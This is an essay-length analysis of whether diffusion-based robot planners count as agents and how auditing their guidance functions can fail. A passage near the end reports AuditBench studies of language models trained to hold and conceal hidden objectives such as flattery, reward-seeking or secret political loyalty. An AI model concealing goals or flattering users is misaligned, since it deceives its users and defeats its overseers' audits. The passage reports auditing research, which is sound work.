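Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the diagram includes. They illustrate this with three reasonable diagrams of the same events, in which a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer. If the diagram includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the blueprint is the decision and the accuracy is the utility. If it leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it leaves out the accuracy instead, the blueprint is the decision and the thermometer becomes the utility.

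The maze planner is similar. In a diagram that contains only the finished plan and its score, the rule for terminal edges makes the plan a decision and the score its utility, even with every network frozen. This is because changing the guidance function changes the plans, but if every plan had the same score, changing that score would not affect the sampler. A diagram with the command, the ball's position and the real reward contains no agent if the planner is frozen, but if engineers retrain the planner after each change, the command is a decision and the reward is its utility.

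Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this kind of dependence is unavoidable. They list four properties that a system needs to have agency: a boundary, being the source of its own actions, a goal, and behaviour that adapts to its inputs. They argue that each property depends on a prior choice that the system itself does not settle. For example, one can call a policy adaptive because it gives different actions in different states, or fixed because it always gives the same action in the same state. The replanning loop is adaptive by the first standard but not by the second.

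Part of the dispute is verbal, because two people could agree on every entry in the table and still disagree about whether to call the frozen planner an agent. But Abel and colleagues describe the choices as arbitrary, which seems too strong. They suggest that one might choose a frame by how well it predicts or explains behaviour, and by that standard some choices are better than others. For example, Christiano's diagram included all the relevant variables but was still wrong about what the system would try to influence.

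Jørgensen and colleagues tested whether treating a group as one agent helps predict its behavior. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where the citizens of each country voted on how much to pollute. Jørgensen and colleagues then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. When the median vote decided the level, their error was 88.6% lower than the error from predicting no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, it was 9.3% higher. Some of the error in the second case is due to chance, since nobody could know which citizen would be chosen. Even so, the results suggest that whether a group behaves like an agent can depend on how its members' choices are combined.

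A shared objective is not enough to make a group behave like one agent. In another example, two players each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing otherwise. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both, but two separate players can get stuck at 0 because neither gains by switching alone. By the same reasoning, a planner whose parts all have the same objective might not pursue it as well as a single agent could.

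Other researchers doubt that any test of this kind can settle what has goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that behavioural measures depend on assumptions built into the definitions of goals and agents, and that attempts to find goals inside a system depend on how one interprets its internal states. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular, because behaviour can be misleading about what produces it, and that the boundaries of nested systems are often unclear.

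The criticism about behaviour applies less to Kenton and colleagues than to someone who only watches, because their experiments change how the world works and would expose the rock in the pipe. But their method doesn't test how a system adapts. A planner that switched between stored plans for normal and reversed steering would pass the same test as one that worked out new plans. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to try a change that nobody had prepared for, such as rotating every steering command by 90 degrees.

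The choice of variables affects predictions about the planner's behaviour. Suppose a technician rewires the lift buttons in the delivery robot's building tonight. Tomorrow the frozen planner will press the same buttons as before and get out at the wrong floor, although someone who treats it as an agent pursuing the loading bay may expect it to compensate. It could also be wrong to conclude that the planner will never adapt, because engineers may have retrained next month's version on recordings made since the rewiring.

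## Degrees of goal-directedness and the step from proposing to acting

By the causal definition, a planner with frozen networks is not an agent, and neither is any part of it. Other accounts don't require a system to adapt when its actions start to have different effects. Under most of them, agency depends on how well a goal explains a system's behaviour, so a system can be an agent to some degree, or an agent to one observer and not to another.

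### Predicting a planner from its goal

In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) describes several ways to predict what something will do. An observer can work from its physical make-up, from what its designers built it to do, or from what a rational agent in its position would do. Dennett calls the last strategy the intentional stance. The observer decides to treat the thing as rational, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. An intentional system is anything about which this strategy yields many reliable predictions. Dennett thinks that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being such a system.

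This seems to credit too many things with beliefs and desires. Dennett notes that we could describe a lectern as believing it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. But we already knew the lectern would stay where it is, so the supposed desire adds no predictive power. Assuming that a chess opponent wants to win, however, narrows a large number of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen likely ones. People are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but Dennett insists that whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

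The stance works well on a complete delivery robot. Someone who knows that the robot's goal is to reach the loading bay, but knows nothing about denoising, can predict where it will end up from many starting points. The same prediction works without a guidance function if every training recording ended at the bay. The stance is of little use for the guidance function alone, which receives an array of numbers and returns one number.

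Dennett's thermostat suggests why. Its control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other devices, so its internal states are hardly about temperature. If engineers gave it more ways to sense and affect the room, it would become harder to use for anything else, and its states would have a more definite meaning. A guidance function is like the bare thermostat, since its output could steer a sampler or trigger an alarm. Only the complete robot has the connections that make it useful to say that it wants to reach the bay. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) says that any system one can predict in this way counts, "whatever its innards", so it makes no difference that engineers built the robot from two networks.

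### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn a similar idea into a probability. Their observer compares two kinds of description. A device description maps a system's inputs directly to outputs. An agent description gives a utility function that the system maximises, apart from some rate of error. The observer starts by giving each kind a probability of one half, then watches the outputs y that follow the inputs x:

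P(agent | y, x) = M_g(y | x) / [M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)]

M_g is the average probability of those outputs over all the agent descriptions the observer considers, and M_d is the same average over the device descriptions. Both averages weight each description by the observer's prior belief in it.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They compared agents that headed for a balloon with devices that reacted only to their last move and the cell in front of them. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was more than 200 million times as likely as the agent description. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent description was about 900 times as likely. The agent description was also much more likely when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away.

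A system can count as an agent here even if it only reacts. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of weights, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. The same applies to a frozen maze planner. In a maze of 100 cells, a table with one of four moves for each cell takes 200 yes-or-no choices to specify, while naming the goal cell takes fewer than seven. If the planner heads for that cell from every other cell, the agent description is far shorter, even though the planner cannot learn.

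The parts are harder to classify. Without guidance, the maze model heads for a different place on each trip. Whether it looks like an agent depends on whether the observer allows its goals to change. When the triangle abandoned one balloon for another, the agent description did far better than the device description if it allowed goals to switch, and far worse if it didn't. A hand-written guidance function is a device because it is a short formula. But the shortest good description of a learned one might be that it tries to predict returns accurately, which would make it an agent whose goal is accuracy rather than reaching the loading bay.

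### Measuring goal-directedness on three routes

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a score that they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a utility function U than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single choice among n options, the goal-based prediction is

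π_β(d) = exp(βU(d)) / Σ exp(βU(d′))

where the sum runs over all the options d′. A β of zero means choosing at random, and a large β means nearly always choosing the best option. The score uses whichever β predicts best:

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log π_β(D)] + log n

Here π is the system's actual policy, D is its choice, and E_π is an average over the choices it makes. The logarithms are natural, so scores are in nats. A system that chooses at random scores zero, and one that always takes the single best of n options scores log n. A mouse that can tell whether the cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time, scores 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 0.69.

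Without guidance, the delivery robot uses routes A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose U assigns them values of 2, 1 and 0. The best-fitting β is about 0.83, which predicts probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116. The average log probability of the robot's choice is −0.901 under that prediction and −1.099 under uniformly random choice. The score is the difference, 0.197 nats.

With guidance, the probabilities become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. No utility function can predict the robot's choices better than those probabilities do, and they beat random choice by only 0.0097 nats. So giving the robot an objective lowers its score from about 0.20 to at most 0.01. Over 50 deliveries, the evidence for a goal would typically be about 19,000 to one without the objective and less than two to one with it.

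The guidance function had a large effect, but it favoured C while the model favoured A, so the two nearly cancelled out. MEG compares behaviour with a baseline in which every option is equally likely, so it can't distinguish two opposed preferences from no preference. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as a measure of evidence and warn that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

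The score also doesn't measure direction, so a robot that reliably does badly on a utility function scores as highly as one that reliably does well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance. The table shows both versions of the score, calculated using the guidance function's own returns, which are 0, 0.7 and 2.1 for the three routes.

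| Planner | Probabilities of A, B and C | MEG | MEG with a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Guided sampling | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Guided sampling, guide scale doubled | 0.07, 0.15, 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Best of 50 unguided plans | 0.00, 0.005, 0.995 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

With the sign, the score rises as guidance gets stronger, as expected. The second and fourth rows use the same trajectory model and guidance function, yet one planner scores close to zero and the other close to the maximum of 1.10. The difference comes entirely from the sampler, which nobody in this dispute usually proposes as the agent.

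Replacing the uniform baseline with the trained model's own probabilities would assume the guidance-only view, because it would treat whatever the model prefers as neutral. The unguided robot would score zero and the guided one 0.35 nats, so all the goal-directedness would seem to come from guidance. But a second robot whose model has learned probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and which needs no guidance, would also score zero despite behaving identically to the guided one.

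MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect. The guidance function alone therefore has zero goal-directedness towards any utility that depends on where the robot goes, because its score doesn't affect the robot unless a sampler uses it. The trajectory model also has zero goal-directedness towards such a utility if nobody executes its plans.

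The result also depends on what counts as the choice. All three routes end at the loading bay, so choosing among them is no evidence that the robot has the goal of getting there. Suppose instead that the choice is the whole series of motor commands, and that random commands would reach the bay one time in a million. A robot that always arrives then scores log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, with or without guidance. This score is far larger than the differences between the routes, and it comes from the trajectory model.

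### Choosing a frame

MacDermott and colleagues treat this dependence on variables as a limitation of their measure, but Abel and colleagues think no measure of agency can avoid something like it. They use the term "reference frame" for the observer's choices about a system's boundary, the source of its actions, its goal and its adaptiveness, and they leave its mathematical definition to later work.

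The guided planner can be the source of its own actions if the boundary surrounds both networks, because the guidance function's gradient then comes from inside the system. If the boundary surrounds only the trajectory model, the same gradient changes the plan from outside. The choice of what counts as a goal matters more for the guidance function alone. Abel and colleagues note that one can describe a broken thermostat that always outputs 20° as wanting 20°, and describing a formula as wanting to give high scores to route C is no more informative.

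*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) also makes agency relative to an interpretation, but the interpretation must fit how the machine works. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot observe the full state of the world. The interpreter assigns a belief to each internal state of the machine. Those beliefs must change with new inputs as probability theory requires, and the machine's outputs must be the best given its beliefs and a goal. The machine together with such an interpretation is an agent, even if its beliefs about the world are false. A sampled planner would rarely qualify, because it often executes plans that are not the best by its own score.

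### What the whole can do that the parts can't

Wong (2025) complains that researchers usually just assume that artificial systems can act, though some philosophers do give criteria for agency. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, unlike those trained by supervised learning, which learn from examples with known answers. Both kinds of system learn to give suitable outputs for their inputs, but only reinforcement learning takes account of how an output affects later inputs, and so of its value as a means to something else.

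By this criterion, neither network in Diffuser is an agent. One learned to predict noise and the other to predict recorded returns, and neither network's outputs affected what it received next. But when the whole planner runs, it can send the robot away from the loading bay to reach a lift, which is worthwhile only because of where it leads. Butlin's classification may exclude the planner because it wasn't trained by reinforcement learning, but it seems to have the feature he gives as the reason for the classification.

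Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* also discusses Butlin's 2023 argument that some reinforcement learning systems act for reasons, because they represent which states follow from which actions and how valuable those states are, and use both to choose what to do. In a diffusion planner, the trajectory model holds the first kind of information and the guidance function holds the second, so only the two together could meet Butlin's condition.

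A whole can have a property that its parts lack, as a pair of scissors can cut paper although neither blade can alone. The planner could therefore be an agent even if neither of its networks is one. Combining the frozen networks makes the planner sensitive to means and ends, but does not give it the ability to adapt that the causal definition requires.

Dung doesn't accept that such systems act for reasons, which he thinks may require being able to reflect on one's reasons and reject them. He rates systems on five dimensions instead:

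- **goal-directedness**, or aiming for certain states in many situations and maintaining them despite disturbances;
- **autonomy**, or starting activity without someone's prompting and, at higher levels, relying more on learning than on built-in knowledge;
- **efficacy**, or affecting the world without someone else's help;
- **planning**, or making choices that depend on one another over a long period;
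- **intentionality**, or acting for reasons.

A system with no goal-directedness is not an agent, whatever its other abilities. One system has more agency than another if it is equal or higher on every dimension and higher on at least one. Otherwise, there may be no answer to which has more. Dung assumes that artificial agents are possible, on the grounds that a theory that excluded them could not describe how AI systems differ.

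*Agency as a functional kind* (2026), a newer proposal, identifies agency with the ability to model what would happen if one acted in different ways. This fits the guidance-only view particularly badly, because in a diffusion planner that ability comes mainly from the trajectory model, which can generate 50 plans together with the states they would lead to. The trajectory model still does not fully meet this definition, which concerns the outcomes of an agent's own actions, because it only generates plans and does not act.

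### From a displayed plan to a running robot

Four hypothetical delivery systems have identical trajectory models and guidance functions. The first displays one plan on a dispatcher's screen. The second executes one plan to the end without observing the world again. The third observes the world and replans after every action. The fourth does the same and keeps a memory between deliveries.

Executing the plan gives the system a direct effect on the world. On Dung's scale, a system that only presents information for a person to act on has no efficacy. One that acts under a person's supervision has low efficacy, and one that acts successfully in the physical world without help or monitoring has high efficacy. The second system can therefore have high efficacy even though it only carries out a list of commands.

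Replanning lets the system correct errors. Suppose a trip takes 32 moves and each one misses by a random amount, typically 5 cm. The second system's errors accumulate, so it typically ends up about 28 cm (5 × √32) from where it planned to be. If each new plan corrects the whole error so far, the third system ends up about 5 cm away. Replanning matters even more when the world changes. Suppose one of two doors opens at random after the robot sets off. The second system gets through half the time, no better than chance, so it scores zero on MEG for getting through. The third can look before choosing, so it can get through every time and score 0.69 nats.

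Memory makes the system more persistent. If the fourth system finds route C locked in the morning, it can give C a weight of zero in the afternoon and choose A or B with equal probability. The third would still set out along C 40% of the time. The fourth could also resume a delivery after a power cut. If it records its commands and the movements that follow, ordinary program code could detect that someone had reversed the steering and swap the commands, so the system would adapt to a change in what its actions do without retraining.

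The table shows the first of the four systems that each account can plausibly treat as an agent.

| Account | First system that can qualify | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Displayed plan | Its goal predicts the plan, as with a chess program's moves |
| Biehl and Virgo | Displayed plan, if it is the best by the system's own beliefs | The actions can exist only in the interpretation |
| Orseau and colleagues | Blind execution | A goal can be the best description of an undisturbed trip |
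| MacDermott and colleagues | Blind execution | The plan now affects where the robot goes |
| Dung | Replanning | The robot keeps to its goal despite disturbances |
| Causal definition | Memory, if the program uses it to adapt | The system's policy can change when its actions have different effects |
| Abel and colleagues | No fixed answer | It depends on the frame |

The accounts differ on where agency begins, but all four systems use the same networks. If the third system is an agent and the first is not, the difference in this comparison must come from the replanning loop, which is ordinary program code, rather than from the trajectory model or the guidance function.

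### Tools and their users

If a guidance function becomes part of an agent when engineers connect it to other parts, a hammer might seem to become part of an agent when a carpenter picks it up. Any tool with a user would then be an agent. Abel and colleagues cite a similar example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing.

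One can accept that the carpenter and hammer together are an agent without treating every tool as an agent, because it matters who or what notices that the result differs from the goal and chooses the next action accordingly. The carpenter sees that the nail has bent and changes the angle of the next blow. In the first delivery system, the dispatcher checks where the robot is and decides whether to ask for another plan. The dispatcher could use a paper map instead of the planner, but nobody would correct anything if the dispatcher were gone. The third system would keep correcting its course with no people present.

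The answer is less clear when a person carries out the actions but does not choose them. Suppose a courier follows spoken directions from a navigation program that detects each missed turn and works out a new route. On Dung's scale the program has no efficacy, because a person does all the driving. But the program makes most of the corrections, and the courier acts much like a motor. The courier still makes some decisions, such as driving round a hole in the road that the program can't detect, or going home. A dispatcher who approves every displayed plan without reading it decides even less. Each plan is still formally a proposal, but the planner is in effect choosing where the robot goes.

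## What an audit of the guidance function can and cannot establish

If a planner's objective is in a separate component, people can examine it before the robot moves. An engineer could open the guidance file, see that no term penalises hitting things, and add one. How much this helps depends on whether a person can understand the guidance function and whether the planner's behaviour follows from it.

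### From a written cost to a value network

Short formulas are the easiest guidance functions to audit. An example is the cost function that Yu, Cai and Xu used to coordinate several robots. A reader can see that it penalises collisions and excessive speed, and can see what it leaves out.

Huang, Balim and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control*, steered a four-legged robot with a mixture of written and learned terms:

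R(τ) = α_nn R_nn(τ) + α_an R_an(τ)

R_an is a formula, R_nn is a neural network, and the two α's are weights that the user sets. One written term keeps the joints near a target posture:

R_posture(τ) = −(1/H) Σ ‖q_t − q_tar‖²

Here q_t is the list of joint angles at step t, q_tar is the target and H is the number of steps. If one joint is 0.2 radians off throughout the plan and the rest are on target, the term is −0.04.

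Huang and colleagues had no such formula for the height of the robot's body, because height is not among the robot's observations, so they trained a network to predict the height reward from the planned movements. Energy use is an intermediate case. The training labels came from a readable formula for mechanical power, but the planner uses a network that learned to predict them. An auditor can read the formula, but has to test the network to find out whether it learned to match it.

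Value networks are the hardest guidance functions to interpret. Diffuser's return predictor J is built like part of the trajectory model, so there is little reason to expect it to be much easier to understand than that model. Zhang and Guo guide sampling with a learned reward function and a learned model of how the world responds to actions, so neither guide is a hand-written formula.

Even a perfect understanding of R would not fully explain the robot's behaviour in Huang and colleagues' study. After each denoising round, the program can reset any joint angle that falls outside its allowed range to the nearest limit, a step they call projection. It can also generate up to 100 candidate plans and keep the one with the highest score. They also fine-tuned the trajectory model on the planner's own trips, giving more weight to trips with high returns and discarding the worst. Those returns came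 from the simulator rather than from R, so the model learned from an objective that is not in the guidance function.

A score's influence also depends on the guide scale. Janner and colleagues set it to 0.1 for most tasks but to 0.0001 for one set of hopper recordings, where the same score had a thousandth of the influence.

### Comparing reward functions without training a policy

One way to test an unreadable reward function is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that this can mislead. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C above B. The policy still goes to A, so the reward looks correct. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the state the user likes least.

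They propose comparing reward functions directly, with a distance called EPIC. The calculation first removes potential-based shaping, which adds rewards that don't change the best policy:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over them. The program then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a set of test transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

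Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where they knew the true reward. They compared the true reward with four learned rewards and a fifth reward, Mirage, that they designed to make the method fail. Mirage matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The table gives EPIC distances from the true reward for three sources of test transitions. The last column gives the return, under the true reward, of a policy trained on each reward. A policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.19.

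| Reward function | Random actions | Expert | Both | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Inferred from behaviour, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Inferred from behaviour, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

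For the four learned rewards, a small distance was associated with a good policy. But with random or expert transitions, Mirage had a smaller distance than any of them, although the policy trained on it was among the worst. Only the combined data covered the route around the wall and places far enough from the goal to reveal Mirage's flaw. An audit of a guidance function has the same weakness if nobody tests the function in the situations where it is wrong.

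Gleave and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the return lost by optimising the wrong reward, but the bound is loose. If rewards are 1 or −1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, the largest possible loss is 200. A distance of 0.036 guarantees only that the loss is at most about 58, even when the test transitions match the policies' behaviour exactly.

Later work has tried to improve on EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike their training data, where their values are inaccurate. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proves that a small EPIC distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns possible in the environment. The STARC distances do guarantee this, and are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Over 49,152 pairs of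 rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and loss was 0.856 for one of the STARC distances, 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for the 2022 method.

STARC distances depend on how the environment works. The two lift rewards from earlier have a distance of zero in a building where the lift stops at both floors equally often, but they would have to be compared again if it always stopped at the same floor. The estimates can also be noisy. In a simulated arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent rewards, though the method still ranked the alternatives in the expected order. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity (2025)* addresses how to compare rewards when the data cover few transitions.

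None of these experiments used a diffusion planner, and the methods don't fully suit one. EPIC and STARC both treat a reward and its double as equivalent, but doubling the return makes guidance stronger. EPIC also requires a reward for each transition, whereas a network like J outputs one number for a whole trajectory. An auditor could instead correlate the total scores of whole plans. Gleave and colleagues tried this simpler method as a baseline, and it gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, partly because the starting positions varied. Varying starting positions are less of a problem for a planner, because every plan in a comparison can start from the same state.

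Auditors also need a reward to compare the guidance function with. For most real tasks, nobody has the true reward, but engineers could still compare a retrained guidance function with the last version they approved.

### Looking for objectives inside a network

An auditor can also examine a reward network's internal activity. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that represents this activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that people can name each feature. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder (2025)* describes a reward model with a built-in sparse autoencoder, which lets an auditor trace each score to a few features. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound (2026)* uses a reward signal to find features. One responds to mathematical symbols, and another responds to words such as "formula" and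 "remember" but also to common function words. The paper does not claim that either feature causes the model's reasoning.

Both results come from language models, where an auditor can label a feature by reading the words that activate it. A feature in a walking robot's value network would be activated by a pattern of joint angles and speeds, which may be harder to name.

Other audits look for an objective that someone has deliberately hidden. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which teams of people examined a language model trained to have a reward-seeking objective and to conceal it. Three of the four teams found the objective.

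AuditBench repeats this kind of test on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many opening passages for the target to continue. Tools that examine a model's internal activity did less well overall but sometimes helped a lot. For one model that was biased against AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the success rate from 1 in 16 runs to 8 in 16.

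These audits are more informative about the trajectory model than about the guidance function, because they test for goals in a network that has no separate objective. Models trained on demonstrations of a behaviour were harder to audit than models trained on documents describing it. Across tools, the investigator succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which was trained on demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession. Trajectory models also learn from demonstrations, but nobody normally trains them to conceal anything, so they could be easier to audit than these language models.

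One of the auditor's tools is to force a language model to begin its answer with chosen words and see how it continues. A close equivalent in a planner is to write a state into the plan, such as a position in a crowded lobby, and see how the trajectory model fills in the rest.

### A delivery cost with no term for pedestrians

Suppose the auditor understands the guidance function perfectly. If it gives two plans the same score, their relative probability comes entirely from the trajectory model:

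if h(τ₁) = h(τ₂), then p̃(τ₁)/p̃(τ₂) = p(τ₁)/p(τ₂)

This is common because a guidance function usually covers only part of the behaviour. For example, the contact formula in Diffuser's block stacking covered only the first half of each plan. After that, whether the arm touched the block depended on the trajectory model and the separate classifier for finished stacks.

If a delivery robot's only cost is travel time in minutes, then h = exp(−time). A plan that goes straight through a crowded lobby takes four minutes and one that goes around the crowd takes five, so h gives the direct plan about 2.7 times the weight. One trajectory model was trained on drivers who avoided people, and one in 1,000 of its plans goes through the crowd. Another was trained on trips through an empty building at night, and half of its plans go through the crowd. The table shows how often the robot drives through the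 crowd with each model.

| Trajectory model learned from | No guidance | Guided sampling | Fastest of 50 unguided plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who avoided people | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.9% |
| Trips through an empty building | 50% | 73% | Almost 100% |

Both rows use the same cost function, so auditing it would give the same result for both robots. The sampler also affects what the robot does. With the careful drivers' model, choosing the fastest of 50 plans sends the robot through the crowd about 18 times as often as guided sampling does.

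The four-legged robot shows the same dependence on the trajectory model. When Huang and colleagues gave the rear legs a straighter target posture, the robot relied mostly on its front legs to walk. When they rewarded saving energy, the robot used 20% less energy but also lifted its feet less. An auditor who read only the energy term might not expect this lower foot lift. It could matter on rough ground, where Huang and colleagues used a separate learned reward for lifting the feet.

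Fine-tuning the trajectory model had a much larger effect. In simulation at a commanded speed of one metre per second, the robot completed 18.4% of runs with the original model and 98.8% with the fine-tuned one.

### How gradient guidance changes the objective

Gradient guidance only approximates p(τ)h(τ), because it acts on plans that are still noisy. Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, compare the score that exact guidance would use at noise level i with the one that a network like J learns to predict:

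exact: log E[exp(J(τ⁰)) | τⁱ]

learned: E[J(τ⁰) | τⁱ]

τ⁰ is a finished plan, and the average is over all the finished plans that the noisy plan τⁱ might become. Suppose one noisy plan has a 10% chance of finishing with a return of 5 and otherwise finishes with 0, while another always finishes with a return of 1. The learned score is 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second, so it favours the second. The exact score is about 2.8 for the first and 1 for the second, so it favours the first. Here the approximation makes the planner less inclined to gamble than the formula implies, which the user might prefer. Either way, the auditor could not have predicted it from the returns alone.

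Even if the guidance were exact, an auditor could not consider the objective by itself. Lu and colleagues point out in their work on exact guidance that the correct adjustment to a noisy plan depends on both the objective and the trajectory model, because the trajectory model determines which finished plans the noisy plan might become.

Lee and Choi call the difference between the exact and learned nudges the guidance gap. They prove that for some noisy plan the gap is at least proportional to √d, where d is the number of entries in the plan, so this lower bound doubles when the plan has four times as many entries. The gap for a typical plan could be smaller. They also report that inaccurate guidance can push plans away from anything the robot could carry out. To counter this, they find the recorded trajectories closest to the current plan and project the plan onto a simplified space built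 from them. This may make the plans more reliable, but it adds another influence on behaviour that is not in J.

A formula can be easy to read and still have no effect on the plan. Suppose a written cost is 1 for any position inside a closed wing and 0 everywhere else. The cost is constant on each side of the boundary, so its gradient is zero on both sides. If the program evaluates the formula directly on the partly denoised plan, the gradient will not move a plan that runs through the middle of the wing. Janner and colleagues' approximation assumes that the guidance function is sufficiently smooth, and this one is not.

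### Scores for half-formed plans

The planner often applies the guidance function to arrays that are still mostly noise, whereas an auditor would naturally test it on finished plans, because people can understand those. Some planners instead score a single best estimate of the finished plan. If a noisy plan could still pass a pillar on the left or the right, the best estimate may be the average of the two paths, which goes through the pillar. A collision cost would then penalise the plan even though neither path hits the pillar.

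*VaLoP* (Kim, 2026) shows that the two usual estimates of the correct nudge, one from this kind of best guess and one from a learned value model, are least accurate at high noise, when the broad shape of the result is still undecided. In an image generator, a single guided step raised the target score less than half as much at high noise as at low noise. If the same is true of planners, a guidance function may be accurate about small details of a route but much less accurate while the choice of route is still open.

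A value model can also have learned from different data than the generator. Kim's analysis implies that at high noise its guidance then reflects the average reward in its own training data, rather than the average over what the generator would produce. Diffuser avoids most of this mismatch because J and the trajectory model learned from the same recordings. The mismatch could return if engineers replaced the trajectory model but kept an approved guidance function.

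Kim's remedy evaluates the score one denoising step ahead, where the plan is less noisy, and carries the result back to the current step. A faster version had the highest success rates among the methods compared on two sets of robot tasks, which suggests that more accurate guidance helps robots as well as image generators.

Planners that choose among finished plans are easier to audit because they avoid both the approximate nudges and the noisy inputs. But the trajectory model still determines the choice among equally scored plans, and large batches introduce the overrated plans that Ki and colleagues found.

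### Auditing the two parts together

An audit that could tell the two robots in the lobby apart would have to test the model and the guidance function together:

1. Choose the situations, including rare and dangerous ones, and start every test from the same set of states.
2. Sample plans with guidance off, which means no gradient, no ranking of candidates and no projection.
3. Sample with guidance on, using the same guide scale, batch size and other settings as the robot in service.
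4. Sample with the guidance reversed, so that it favours what it used to penalise.
5. Sample with placebo guidance, which pushes the plan about as hard but has nothing to do with the task. A network trained on shuffled returns would serve.
6. Carry out the plans in a simulator and measure the outcomes people care about, including those with no term in the guidance function.

Comparing samples taken with guidance on and off reveals the sampler's effective objective. If sampling is exact, the delivery robot's guided probability of taking each route, divided by its unguided probability, is proportional to that route's written weight of 1, 2 or 8. Suppose a real sampler with guidance on instead took routes A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. Dividing these by the unguided probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives effective weights in the proportions 1, 1.75 and 3.75, so relative to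 route A, the planner would be giving route C less than half its written weight.

Reversed and placebo guidance help explain the other effects. If the robot keeps away from pedestrians whether the guidance is normal or reversed, its caution probably comes from the trajectory model. If it stumbles as often with the placebo as with the real guidance, the stumbling probably comes from the pushing rather than from the guidance's particular objective. Li and colleagues used similar logic in their experiments with zero, random and negated rewards, but they retrained the policy each time.

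Rare events require many samples. The careful robot drives through the crowd on about 0.3% of guided trips, so a test of 50 trips would miss this behavior 87% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, an auditor would need about 3,000 trips without an incident. The auditor needs the simulator because a plan contains only the variables that the model predicts. If pedestrians are not among them, a plan that passes through a crowd looks the same as one that passes through an empty lobby.

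Huang and colleagues ran part of such an audit, though they did so to measure performance. The table gives their penalties, where lower is better. Each row has its own scale, so the rows can't be compared.

| What the penalty measures | All off | Gradient only | Best of 100 only | Projection only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint speed | 0.973 | 0.762 | 0.743 | 0.553 |
| Energy | 0.825 | 0.519 | 0.626 | 0.700 |
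| Balance | 0.768 | 0.562 | 0.650 | 0.662 |
| Rear legs, negative target | 0.484 | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.183 |
| Rear legs, positive target | 0.240 | 0.209 | 0.237 | 0.168 |

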